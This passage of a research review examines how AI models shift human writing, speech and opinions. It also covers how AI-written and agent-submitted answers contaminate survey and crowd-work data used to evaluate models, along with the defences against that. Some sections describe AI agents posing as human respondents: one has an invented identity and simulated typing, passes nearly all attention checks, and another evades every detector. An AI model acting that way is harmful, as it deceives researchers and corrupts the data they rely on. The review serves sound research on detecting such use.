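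AI edits can also push writing in a common direction. Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all written in 2021. The students' own revisions had been small and varied. All three models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, toward favouring self-driving cars. Some revisions changed the student's conclusion even when the model was told only to correct the grammar.

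Because of this similarity, human drift toward ChatGPT could raise scores across the whole industry, and the rise could easily be mistaken for general progress. But models that write similar essays don't always give similar labels, as the New York labelling experiment showed with GPT-4 and Llama.

### Published writing since ChatGPT

If enough people write with AI, the effect should show up in published text. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, analyses more than 880,000 texts. About 778,000 of these are stories from a Reddit writing forum, local news articles from the website Patch, and computer science abstracts, arranged in monthly series that start in January 2018.

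For each month, the researchers calculated how much the texts varied in complexity. Their measure combined five features, including the richness of the vocabulary and the distance between grammatically linked words. They also used a detector to estimate the share of texts written by AI.

After ChatGPT's release, variety declined in all three sources. In the paper abstracts, it was already falling, and the decline became nearly three times as steep. In the news articles, it had been rising slightly, then dropped immediately and kept falling. On Reddit, it had been roughly flat, then began to decline gradually.

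Sourati and colleagues also used a Granger test, which checks whether past AI use and past variety together predict later variety better than past variety alone. Past AI use improved the predictions for the abstracts and the Reddit stories but not for the news. The researchers suggest that editorial standards may have protected news writing, but a simpler explanation is that the news test had too little data to detect a relationship. The tests for Reddit and the news looked back 20 months, which meant estimating about 40 coefficients from a few dozen usable months. The negative news result therefore means little, and the positive Reddit result is fragile.

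A separate experiment gives firmer evidence about what AI editing does. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, following neutral instructions such as "rephrase". The meaning stayed nearly the same, but the texts became more alike in complexity, with statistically significant reductions in variance ranging from 21% to 50%. But when Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance in their complexity rose by about 23%, although this increase was not quite statistically significant.

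Rewriting also made authors' traits harder to predict from their texts. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict an author's party, age or personality from original texts, then applied them to rewritten versions. For speeches by members of the US Congress, the classifiers' F1 score for party fell from 0.66 to 0.59, and they labelled more Republicans as Democrats. The speakers' politics were the same in both versions, so a study of texts could report a political shift that never happened in people.

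Changes in vocabulary extend beyond English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of sentences from news articles and compared its continuations with the real second halves. In 100,000 English sentences, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 continuations, while the human writers used it in 16. Verbs with this meaning were among the model's most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

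Juzek then counted how often each language's 20 most overused words appeared in news before and after ChatGPT's release. They became more common in 26 of the 34 languages between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, with an average change of +15.1% across all 34. Words that the model used as often as people did became 4.5% less common. For the top 50 overused words, the average rise was 9.9%.

This is a change in the average, not in variety. Every newspaper could use "emphasize" more often while differing from the others as much as before, and Juzek notes that the result does not mean languages are becoming more similar overall. Models also differ in which words they overuse. When Juzek ranked English words by how much each model overused them, the correlation with GPT's ranking was 0.85 for Claude Haiku but 0.46 for Gemini. Models seem to be more alike in their tendency to produce balanced arguments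 than in the particular words they favor.

### Words in unscripted speech

Spontaneous speech is better evidence about people themselves than writing is, because a speaker has no time to copy a chatbot's sentences. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* that words typical of language models had become more common in conference talks, but researchers often read talks from a script that AI may have helped write.

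*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) therefore used 22 million words from conversational podcasts about science and technology, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022 for each podcast. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more common on a weighted average, while 87 of their synonyms showed no significant change. Fourteen of the twenty words rose and six fell, and "crucial", a word that models often overuse, became about a quarter less common.

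A much larger study tried to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted speech. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a synthetic control, which is a comparison made from other words whose frequency had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release.

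Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers in science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44% more than the comparison predicted. The increase was 9% in a sample covering all subjects, while use fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 rose in use, 13 of them clearly.

Then "delve" declined, ending 15% below the predicted level in science and technology and 35% below it in the general sample. By then the word had become well known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI had released the newer GPT-4o to free users. Speakers may have started avoiding the word, or they may have encountered it less. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed above the predicted level. In terms of the drift formula, people sometimes switch away from a model's choice, and may do so faster once they recognize it.

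Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers randomly chose which of two synonyms the chatbot would use, such as "mug" or "cup". When people described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the other word 17% of the time. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures without the chatbot. They still used its word 58% of the time, compared with 23% for the other word.

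Most of the effect therefore carried over to new items, at least for a few minutes. But the words were interchangeable, so nobody had a reason to resist switching. Someone who starts saying "mug" has not changed their view of anything, and a person can pick up "meticulous" from a chatbot while disagreeing with it about what counts as careful work. The speech studies show that people absorb some of the models' habits, but they do not measure the kind of judgment that evaluators usually collect.

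### The Lock-in Hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim about opinions, that people and AI could teach each other the same false belief until neither can correct it. It supports this claim with a mathematical model, a simulation and data from real chatbot users.

In the mathematical model, a group of people and an AI try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, everyone gets a new, imprecise measurement. The AI combines people's current beliefs, and each person combines the AI's answer with their own measurements. People treat that answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI earlier. They therefore count the same evidence twice, become too confident, and pass that overconfidence back to the AI.

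How much weight people and the AI give each other determines whether this gets out of hand. Let n be the number of people, a the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and b the weight each person gives the AI's. One trip from people to the AI and back multiplies the recycled confidence by:

n × a × b

If this product is 0.5, the recycled confidence halves on each trip and new measurements gradually correct any mistakes. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements arrive at a constant rate and soon have almost no influence. Chance errors from the early rounds then become permanent. With 100 people, the product is 4 when both weights are 0.2, and 0.25 when both are 0.05.

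In the model, a product above 1 leads to the most extreme form of circular agreement, in which people and AI agree almost perfectly on a wrong answer. Even a billion users don't guarantee this outcome, because the weight on each user may be correspondingly small. An AI that simply averages its users' beliefs gives each person a weight of 1/n, so the product reduces to b. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI's answer more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues similarly point out that people trust each member of a large group less than they would trust a friend. Their basic model also leaves out conversations between people, which could correct errors or spread them.

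For the simulation, the researchers had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people with different opinions on a controversial topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that summarized the group's opinions and reported them back. On all four topics, the opinions started spread out and ended close together near one end of the scale.

This simulation illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about people. All 100 participants were copies of one model with instructions about how far to trust the authority, and they received no new facts that might have changed their answers. Since even models from different companies tend to give similar answers, copies of the same model may converge much more readily than people would.

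The data from real users come from WildChat, a collection of conversations on a website that offered free access to ChatGPT models. Qiu and colleagues used 837,989 conversations spanning about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how closely related two randomly chosen concepts were. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

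Over the year, the variety of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. There was more consistent evidence that the trend changed when the website switched to a new model version. On the main measure, it turned downward after all three switches that the researchers could test. On other measures, the results for one of the switches were mostly not significant.

Qiu and colleagues interpret these breaks as signs of a feedback loop, since newer versions had learned from more recent human data. But a new version also changes what people use a chatbot for. If it is better at one kind of task, users may ask for help with that task more often, which would make their messages less varied without affecting their beliefs. People can also ask about the same topic, such as abortion, and hold different views on it. The WildChat result suggests that the way people use chatbots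 changed, but it doesn't show that their opinions converged.

### Other explanations for the trends

Trends over time can have causes other than AI's influence on people, and the studies deal with these causes to very different degrees.

Variety may have fallen because the sample came to include different people. If the two people who gave the most extreme ratings in the first example stop taking part, the variance falls from 2 to 0.67 although nobody has changed their mind. To check for this in WildChat, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users individually. Among these users, variety fell after new versions on all six measures, but the fall was statistically significant on only two. It was not significant on the main measure (p = 0.07).

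Juzek could not make a similar check, because the news collection doesn't record which outlet each sentence came from. The overused words became about a third less common in Persian and 30% less common in Japanese. If changes in the mix of outlets caused those falls, they could also have caused some of the increases.

The topics may have changed instead. "Align" was one of only five words that rose significantly in the podcasts Anderson and colleagues studied, and it is also a technical term in AI, which technology podcasts discussed more after 2022. This explanation works less well for "boast" or "meticulous", which have no special connection with AI.

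Ordinary language change is another possible explanation, since some of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues tested this by analysing the data as if ChatGPT had come out in various earlier months. For 28 false release dates whose follow-up period ended before the real one, the words that ChatGPT uses unusually often showed almost no upward break in trend. The break appeared only with dates close to the actual release. A slow trend that began years earlier would not produce this pattern. But speakers may have picked up the words from other people, so the result does not show that each speaker learned them from a chatbot.

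Undetected AI text is the hardest explanation to rule out for published writing. The detector that Sourati and colleagues used is accurate on texts written entirely by people or entirely by AI, but less is known about how it handles a mixture, such as a human draft that a chatbot has polished. Suppose AI rewrites a fifth of all texts and reduces the variance in complexity among those texts by 35%. If their average complexity stays the same, the variance of the whole collection falls by 7%, even if people's unaided writing is as varied as before.

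Counting telltale words is not a reliable way to find texts written with AI. *Style, Sentiment, and Quality of Undergraduate Writing in the AI Era* examined 4,820 reports by psychology students from 2016 to 2025. Words associated with ChatGPT surged until 2024 and then became less common, possibly because students had learned to hide their use of AI. Unscripted podcasts largely avoid this problem, although the tool that Yakura and colleagues used to identify them was right only about 90% of the time.

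The picture-guessing experiment avoids all of these problems because it randomly assigned the word each person saw. Qiu and colleagues suggest a similar test outside the laboratory, in which a browser extension would alter the chatbot answers that randomly chosen users receive. If researchers also asked those users for their opinions without a chatbot present, they could measure whether the average opinion had moved and whether people's opinions had become more alike.

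## AI-written answers in data meant to come from people

Undetected AI text distorts ratings and survey answers as well as published writing. An AI-written response differs from drift because it puts the model's answer in the dataset even though the person's own view may not have changed.

How much AI use matters depends on what the person asked the model to do. The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* separates AI use that shapes how someone arrives at an answer from use that changes only the wording. A rater who decides that a comment is rude, then has a chatbot correct the grammar of their explanation, has still supplied a human judgment, but a rater who copies the chatbot's verdict on whether the comment is rude has supplied the model's judgment.

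### What a mixture does to the score

Let s be the share of answers that come from the model under test, and A the model's agreement with the answers people gave themselves. If the model always answers a question the same way, it agrees with itself completely, so:

measured agreement = s + (1 − s) × A

If 20% of answers come from the model and the rest agree with it 70% of the time, measured agreement is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 76%, the same score that one round of drift produced in the earlier example. An evaluator who sees only the score cannot tell whether people changed their minds or pasted in the model's answers. Deleting the AI-written answers would bring the score back to 70%, but if the increase came from drift, the score would stay at 76% because people wrote all the answers themselves.

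The effect changes if the answers come from a model other than the one being tested. Suppose respondents paste in ChatGPT's answers and the evaluator is testing a different model. That model's score rises from 70% to 74% if it matches ChatGPT on 90% of items, but falls to 66% if it matches on only half, although it represents people as well as before.

### Estimates from crowd work and surveys

The size of s is hard to establish, because people who paste in AI answers have little reason to admit it. The first estimates date from mid-2023. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) used a classifier to look for AI text in summaries by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and checked the results against keystroke records. The paper estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, according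 to *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026).

A follow-up study on Prolific, a platform designed for research, produced similar figures. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, asked 168 people to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 35% of the summaries were AI-written. The classifier had no information about copying, but it flagged 55% of summaries by people who had copied text, compared with 9% of the others.

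They then ran a larger experiment with 720 people, in which the estimate of AI use depended heavily on the method. In the group with no restrictions, the classifier put AI use at 28%, while 16% of people admitted to it. Only 11% met strict criteria for AI use, such as finishing impossibly fast or leaving in text from ChatGPT's interface. Across the whole experiment, 11 of the 31 people who met these criteria admitted using AI. The researchers had picked a task that is tedious for people and easy for a model, so these figures are probably too high for ordinary survey questions.

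Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked about past behaviour instead. Of about 800 Prolific users, 34% said they had used language models to help with open-ended survey questions. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, reports that about a quarter did so sometimes and fewer than a tenth very often. These figures are shares of people, which can be much larger than the share of answers written with AI help. If a third of participants use AI in one survey out of five, AI affects about 7% of responses.

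Men, Black participants, Republicans, college graduates and newcomers to Prolific were more likely to report using AI, so AI-written answers could replace the views of some groups more than others.

Zhang, Xu and Alvero also compared human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT with answers they generated using language models. The AI answers were more alike and more positive, especially about social groups. People used more concrete and emotional language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans, and some of it was dehumanising. If enough respondents used a chatbot to answer such questions, the public would look more tolerant than it is, and a polite model would look more representative of the public.

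Xu and Malkin found the same uniformity in answers that real participants had submitted. In July and August 2025, they surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They suspected AI use if someone copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open-ended question, or admitted using AI. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, the suspected AI answers had an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for the rest. People wanted drone operators to delete their data in 11% of the suspected answers, compared with 30% of the others.

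In the basic version of the survey, these rules flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk. The Prolific figure is imprecise because it represents only four people out of 50, but the gap is far too large to be chance. The MTurk figure may partly reflect ordinary fraud. About 41% of those participants had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination, and some who said they had used AI may have been clicking at random.

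A larger keystroke study, *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, found a similar rate on Prolific, where about 9% of 928 participants submitted text they could not have typed into the form, despite measures to deter this. The estimate includes answers outsourced to other people as well as to chatbots.

An estimate based on similarity is harder to interpret. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compares survey answers with answers that language models wrote to the same questions, using four surveys from 2021 as a baseline. Xu and Malkin quote its estimate that AI generated roughly 30% of open-ended answers in the later surveys. But someone who has picked up a chatbot's phrasing will also write answers that resemble the chatbot's, so the method can misclassify drift as AI-written text. The podcast studies suggest that people's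 phrasing does shift.

Most of these figures concern free text, while agreement metrics usually need labels or ratings. In Xu and Malkin's study, 67% of suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of other participants. All three chatbots the researchers tried got it right, so many of the suspected users had probably used AI for the writing and then clicked through the rest carelessly. If so, the share of AI-written labels is smaller than the share of AI-written text, and the careless labels lower agreement instead of raising it. A trial registered by Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, should provide better evidence, because its tasks include data labelling. The researchers plan to recruit about 4,000 people and vary their pay and the penalties for using AI.

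### The dispute over AI agents

A browser agent, a program that operates web pages by itself, can answer every question, whether the answer is typed or clicked. Xu and Malkin found no sign of such agents among their participants, but these tools were not widely available in the summer of 2025.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that an AI agent could already answer online surveys while passing as a person. His agent, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, had an invented age, income and education, remembered its earlier answers, and typed one key at a time with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who are not reading. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17. Westwood did not use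 the agent to earn money on a survey platform, and he acknowledged that nobody had measured precisely how common such fraud was.

Prolific then funded a study by Gordon and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, with 5,200 respondents recruited through ten platforms. The researchers detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses from MTurk and in at most 1% from every other platform. Even the flagged responses looked more like the work of older scripted bots than of chatbots, because their quality was poor and chatbots did better than people on most of the study's quality measures.

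Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a conflict of interest in which two of the study's authors, including Gordon, work for Prolific and a third used to advise it. Prolific sells access to human participants, so it benefits from a low estimate. Its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, cites the result in an open letter that also promotes the company's identity checks and bot detection. Westwood declined to collaborate on the study and objects that outsiders cannot verify the result without access to Prolific's detection tool.

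In a test, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With samples of that size, the true error rates could be as high as about 2 or 3%. More importantly, the AI surveys came from only five systems, one of which Prolific had built, so the test is weak evidence that the tool would catch agents designed to avoid detection.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about Westwood's evidence in *Reply to Westwood*, pointing out that he withheld his agent's code. They also argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that checks documents, devices and past behaviour. Gordon co-wrote the reply and Rothschild once advised Prolific, which they disclose. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected this response, but the reply usefully distinguishes between a person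 who gets help from AI and an agent that replaces the person. Gordon and colleagues counted agents separately and also found evidence of people using AI to improve their answers. A low rate of agents is therefore compatible with Xu and Malkin's 8%.

A study from outside Prolific supports the company's claim about its own participants more than its claim about the industry. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that people rarely failed and agents often failed, and counted anyone who failed at least one of the five as possible AI.

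| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from the in-person rate. The other platforms' rates are well above 1%, but they don't count only agents, because a person at home who pastes in text can also fail. The rates may also leave out people who use AI only to improve an answer.

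The range is wide enough to change how a score should be interpreted. Suppose an evaluator measures 76% agreement and every respondent who fails the tests has submitted answers from the model under test. The model's agreement with the remaining people would be about 74% if 6% of respondents failed, and about 59% if 41% failed. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, but many existing datasets come from it.

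### Comparing the defences

Researchers can discourage AI use or try to detect it afterwards. The main methods differ in what they catch and in their side effects.

| Defence | Evidence that it works | Risk to genuine respondents | Effect on data quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking people not to use AI | Suspected use on Prolific fell from 8% to 0%, but the samples were too small to be sure | Nobody excluded | Summaries kept fewer key terms in one experiment |
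| Blocking paste | Suspected use on MTurk fell from 84% to at least 27.5%, by different measures | Inconvenient for people who write elsewhere | Many useless answers on MTurk |
| Keystroke and paste records | Caught every autonomous commercial agent in one test | None of 211 in-person participants flagged | Removes text that nobody typed |
| Hidden instructions | Caught over 40% of simply prompted commercial agents | Under 2% of in-person participants failed | Little direct evidence |
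| Text detectors | Good on fully AI-written answers, poor on agents imitating a person | Depends on the threshold | Can remove more people than agents |

Asking respondents not to use AI takes little effort and has some effect on both people and agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial agents to complete their survey. Claude's agent finished 17 of 30 attempts at the basic version but refused all 30 when the survey included a request to answer without AI. Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30 attempts with that request, each time selecting an option to state that it could not guarantee it would avoid AI. Gemini's agent refused even the basic version.

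The drop in summary quality, which Veselovsky and colleagues found among summaries their classifier had judged human, has two possible explanations. People may have made less effort after being asked not to use AI. Or the request may have reduced the number of AI summaries that the classifier mistook for human ones, which would lower the average because AI summaries kept more key terms. In that case, the lower score would more accurately reflect what people can do.

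Blocking paste makes AI less convenient but doesn't make people more careful. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Another 14% had no keystroke data, perhaps because they had disabled the survey's script. The method may work better on other platforms. It also hides evidence of AI use. In the Prolific summarising experiment, blocking paste alone cut admitted AI use by about two-thirds but the classifier's estimate by only an eighth, so some people may have kept using AI and stopped admitting it.

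Keystroke records work best with a specific rule for excluding participants. About 31% of Xu and Malkin's participants copied or pasted something at least once, often for innocent reasons, so excluding them all would have removed many genuine answers. Records also miss a person who retypes a chatbot's reply, and an agent can imitate typing, as Westwood's did. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' typing test caught only 63% of responses from ChatGPT's browser agent when a person helped it. One expert who knew all the tests in advance built an agent that none of them ever caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 to run, while the payment was only $1, but time and expense will become weaker deterrents as models get faster and cheaper.

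In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), Rilla, Werner and colleagues tested a hidden instruction, which people cannot see but a program reading the page can. The instruction was to include the word "hazelnut", and 16 participants (1.6%) did. Only two of them had also received a suspicious score from reCAPTCHA, a common bot detector, so the two methods mostly caught different people. Several other participants passed every check but gave identical nonsensical answers. Hidden text won't catch someone who shows a chatbot a screenshot, and it could wrongly catch a blind participant whose screen reader reads it aloud.

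Text detectors perform worst when an AI agent imitates a particular respondent through a whole survey. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested six detectors on real survey answers from before 2020 and on AI-written versions. They measured how often a detector rated a random AI response as more likely to be AI than a random human one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best detectors scored 0.79 to 0.93 on answers written entirely by AI and 0.64 to 0.74 on human answers that AI had revised. When an agent imitated a particular respondent, the best detector for each setting averaged only 0.61.

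Wang and colleagues got better results by looking at all of a respondent's answers together. Their agents skipped fewer optional questions than people and wrote answers of more even length. A method based on such patterns raised the average to 0.75. When set to wrongly flag 5% of people, it caught 28% of the agents, compared with 12% for the best existing detectors.

Even by the better figure, if 100 of 1,000 respondents are agents, the method removes 28 of them along with 45 real people, and the share of agents falls only from 10% to about 8%. The real people it removes are likely to be conscientious ones who answer every question at length, so screening can make the sample less representative as well as smaller.

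Better tests can improve the data. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people who took the survey in person. After the researchers removed MTurk respondents who had failed a test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. This suggests that AI-written answers had distorted the result. But some of the people removed may have pasted in text because they saw nothing wrong with doing so, in which case their approval was a real opinion.

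### What researchers do now

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 58 had used it to evaluate model outputs, a use in which AI-written answers can directly create circular agreement. Forty-four had noticed AI use in their data. More experienced researchers reported it more often, which suggests that others had missed it. However, researchers worried about the problem may also have been more likely to take part in the survey.

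Researchers commonly rely heavily on weak signals of AI use. Of the 44 researchers, 28 cited unusually fast completion as a sign. But the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 31 researchers who had taken precautions, 21 warned participants, 19 used attention checks and ten blocked pasting. Westwood's agent passed attention checks almost every time.

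Researchers also disagree about what to do with suspect answers. A little over half of the 44 had excluded some, about a quarter had kept some with a label, and six had kept some and treated them like any other answer. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend comparing results before and after filtering. If filtering changed an agreement score a lot, that would show that the score depends on which answers are treated as human.

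### The exposure that screening leaves behind

All these defences are designed to detect signs that a model produced the answer during the task. Someone who has used a chatbot daily for two years and now types their own opinion shows none of those signs. Rilla and colleagues call this carry-over from earlier AI use "residual spillover" and treat it as separate from AI help during a study. Screening may reduce it slightly, because people who often used ChatGPT were also more likely to use AI in the 2023 summarising task, but most exposed people answer for themselves. Supervising respondents in person can't remove the effects of earlier use either.

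Drift and AI-written answers can together inflate measured agreement. Suppose drift has already raised people's agreement with a model from 70% to 76%, and 20% of responses then come from the model itself. Measured agreement is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.76 = 80.8%. A perfect screen for AI-written responses would lower the score only to 76%, six percentage points above what it would have been without drift.

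## When moving toward the model is learning and when it is contamination

Subtracting the effect of drift from a score assumes that a model should be compared with people's judgments before exposure, and that assumption needs a defence. If a chatbot taught someone that a word they had thought harmless is a slur, their later labels are probably better than their earlier ones. An evaluator who went back to the earlier labels would penalise the model for correctly identifying the slur.

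### The case for unexposed judgments

A test needs a standard that the system under test did not produce, so the more a model has shaped people's judgments, the weaker their agreement with it is as evidence that it is good. Suppose a model is equally likely to be good, matching 90% of unexposed judgments, or mediocre, matching 60%. One match with an unexposed judgment raises the probability that the model is good from 50% to 60%. After five rounds of drift with p = 0.2, the good model would match 97% of judgments and the mediocre one 87%, so a match raises the probability only to 53%. A mismatch lowers it to 20% with or without drift, because drift removes the same proportion of disagreements in both cases.

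This argument doesn't require unexposed people to be right. They make plenty of mistakes, but the model gets no credit for having caused them.

Utilitarians, who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants, face a similar problem, which Jon Elster described in *Sour grapes*, a chapter of Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Keeping the grapes from him then seems harmless, since he no longer wants them, but he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them. People adjust such wants to their options without noticing, and Elster calls them adaptive preferences. The fox's contentment is poor evidence that going without the grapes is good for him, because going without them produced it. Approval from raters who learned their standards from the model has the same weakness.

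### Why earlier judgments may be a poor standard

People's earlier judgments are a noisy target even without AI influence, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Participants answered six of the choices repeatedly over three to five sessions spanning up to two weeks. On average, they departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. A model that always gave each person's usual answer would therefore match only 80% to 94% of their answers.

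Some of these changes looked random. In other cases, participants came to base their decisions on fewer factors, perhaps because they were tired or had concluded that the other factors don't matter. Keswani and colleagues argue that AI should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but the choices alone often don't show the reason for a change.

Another objection is that people have always learned from tools and from one another, so nobody's judgment is free of influence. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that some preferences, such as a parent's concern for a child, could not exist without other people. This is true, but the test requires only independence from the model. An editor who learned the trade from other editors can still provide an independent check on a chatbot. The objection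 becomes stronger as those editors start using the chatbot too.

A view that comes from an AI can also be well supported. Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The Blog of the APA's *why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021) gives the example of smoking bans in Nazi Germany. Their origin is no argument against such bans, because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful. Origins matter more when people can't check a claim themselves. In an example from *The Genetic Fallacy*, people trust a move suggested by the chess computer Deep Blue because they know how it searches for moves, even though they couldn't do the search themselves.

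This is a good defence of the person who changed their mind, but it is less useful to the evaluator. A rater may be fully justified in believing what a reliable chatbot told them, but if that is their only reason, their agreement adds nothing to what the evaluator already knew about the chatbot.

### Which version of a person should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives that an AI system could optimise when its actions can change its user's preferences. An evaluator choosing reference judgments has similar options, and five of them matter most here.

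| Whose preferences count | Attraction | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at the start | Changes caused by the AI earn it no credit | Preserves early mistakes |
| The person's at each moment | Respects what they want now | Can reward the AI for changing them |
| The person's at the end | Allows for learning | Rewards any influence they come to approve of |
| Those they would have had without the AI | Allows for ordinary change | Gives no credit for what the AI taught them |
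| All versions of the person, each of which must find the AI at least as good as no AI | Rules out disputed influence | May rule out everything except doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see any and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, so he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each moment breaks even with the second theory and gains from the third onward, so its best strategy is to convert him. If the system counts only his final preferences, it benefits from converting him from the first step. Counting his initial preferences protects Bob, but only because he started as a sceptic. If he had started as a believer, the same rule would have the system restore his belief whenever he began to have doubts.

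The ratings alone can't show which rule is right. A child might hate the first piano lesson and love the later ones, giving the same ratings of −100 and +100, and most people would be glad the teacher persisted. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that the same influence can seem desirable when an example is retold with its mathematics unchanged.

Toxicity labels from 2019 are an example of the first option in the table. The earlier definition of circular agreement corresponds to the fourth, because it compares people's judgments with those the same people would have made without exposure. The fourth option is usually better for an evaluation today, since views of what counts as insulting have also changed for reasons unrelated to AI. But it still treats anything people learned from the model as a departure from the standard.

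In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests a compromise for personal decisions, which is to treat a person as a group of past and future selves whose different values all count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that it is hard to say how much weight each self should get. An evaluator faces a further difficulty because the model helped to create the later self. If a model matches 70% of someone's earlier judgments and 90% of their later ones, equal weights give a score of 80%, so half of the increase from drift remains in the model's score.

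### Four questions about a change of mind

No single version of a person is always the right standard, so it helps to look at how the person changed. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* takes this approach, arguing that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Four questions help to distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

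- Is there an outside criterion that could show whether the new view is correct?
- Does the person respond to reasons? Someone who does would reconsider after hearing a good objection, or after learning that a supporting fact was false.
- Would the same process have produced the opposite view if the model had leaned the other way?
- Does the person endorse the change on reflection?

The question about the opposite view comes from a puzzle that Vavova (2016) discusses in *Irrelevant Influences*. The philosopher G. A. Cohen studied at Oxford, where most of his generation accepted a distinction between kinds of truth. Those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it, although they knew the same arguments. Cohen worried that he held his view because of where he had studied. Vavova replies that such an influence is sometimes, but not always, evidence of error. Every belief has an irrelevant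 cause, so discarding all beliefs that have one would leave people with nothing to believe. But someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt that belief, even though the discovery is not evidence about Maine.

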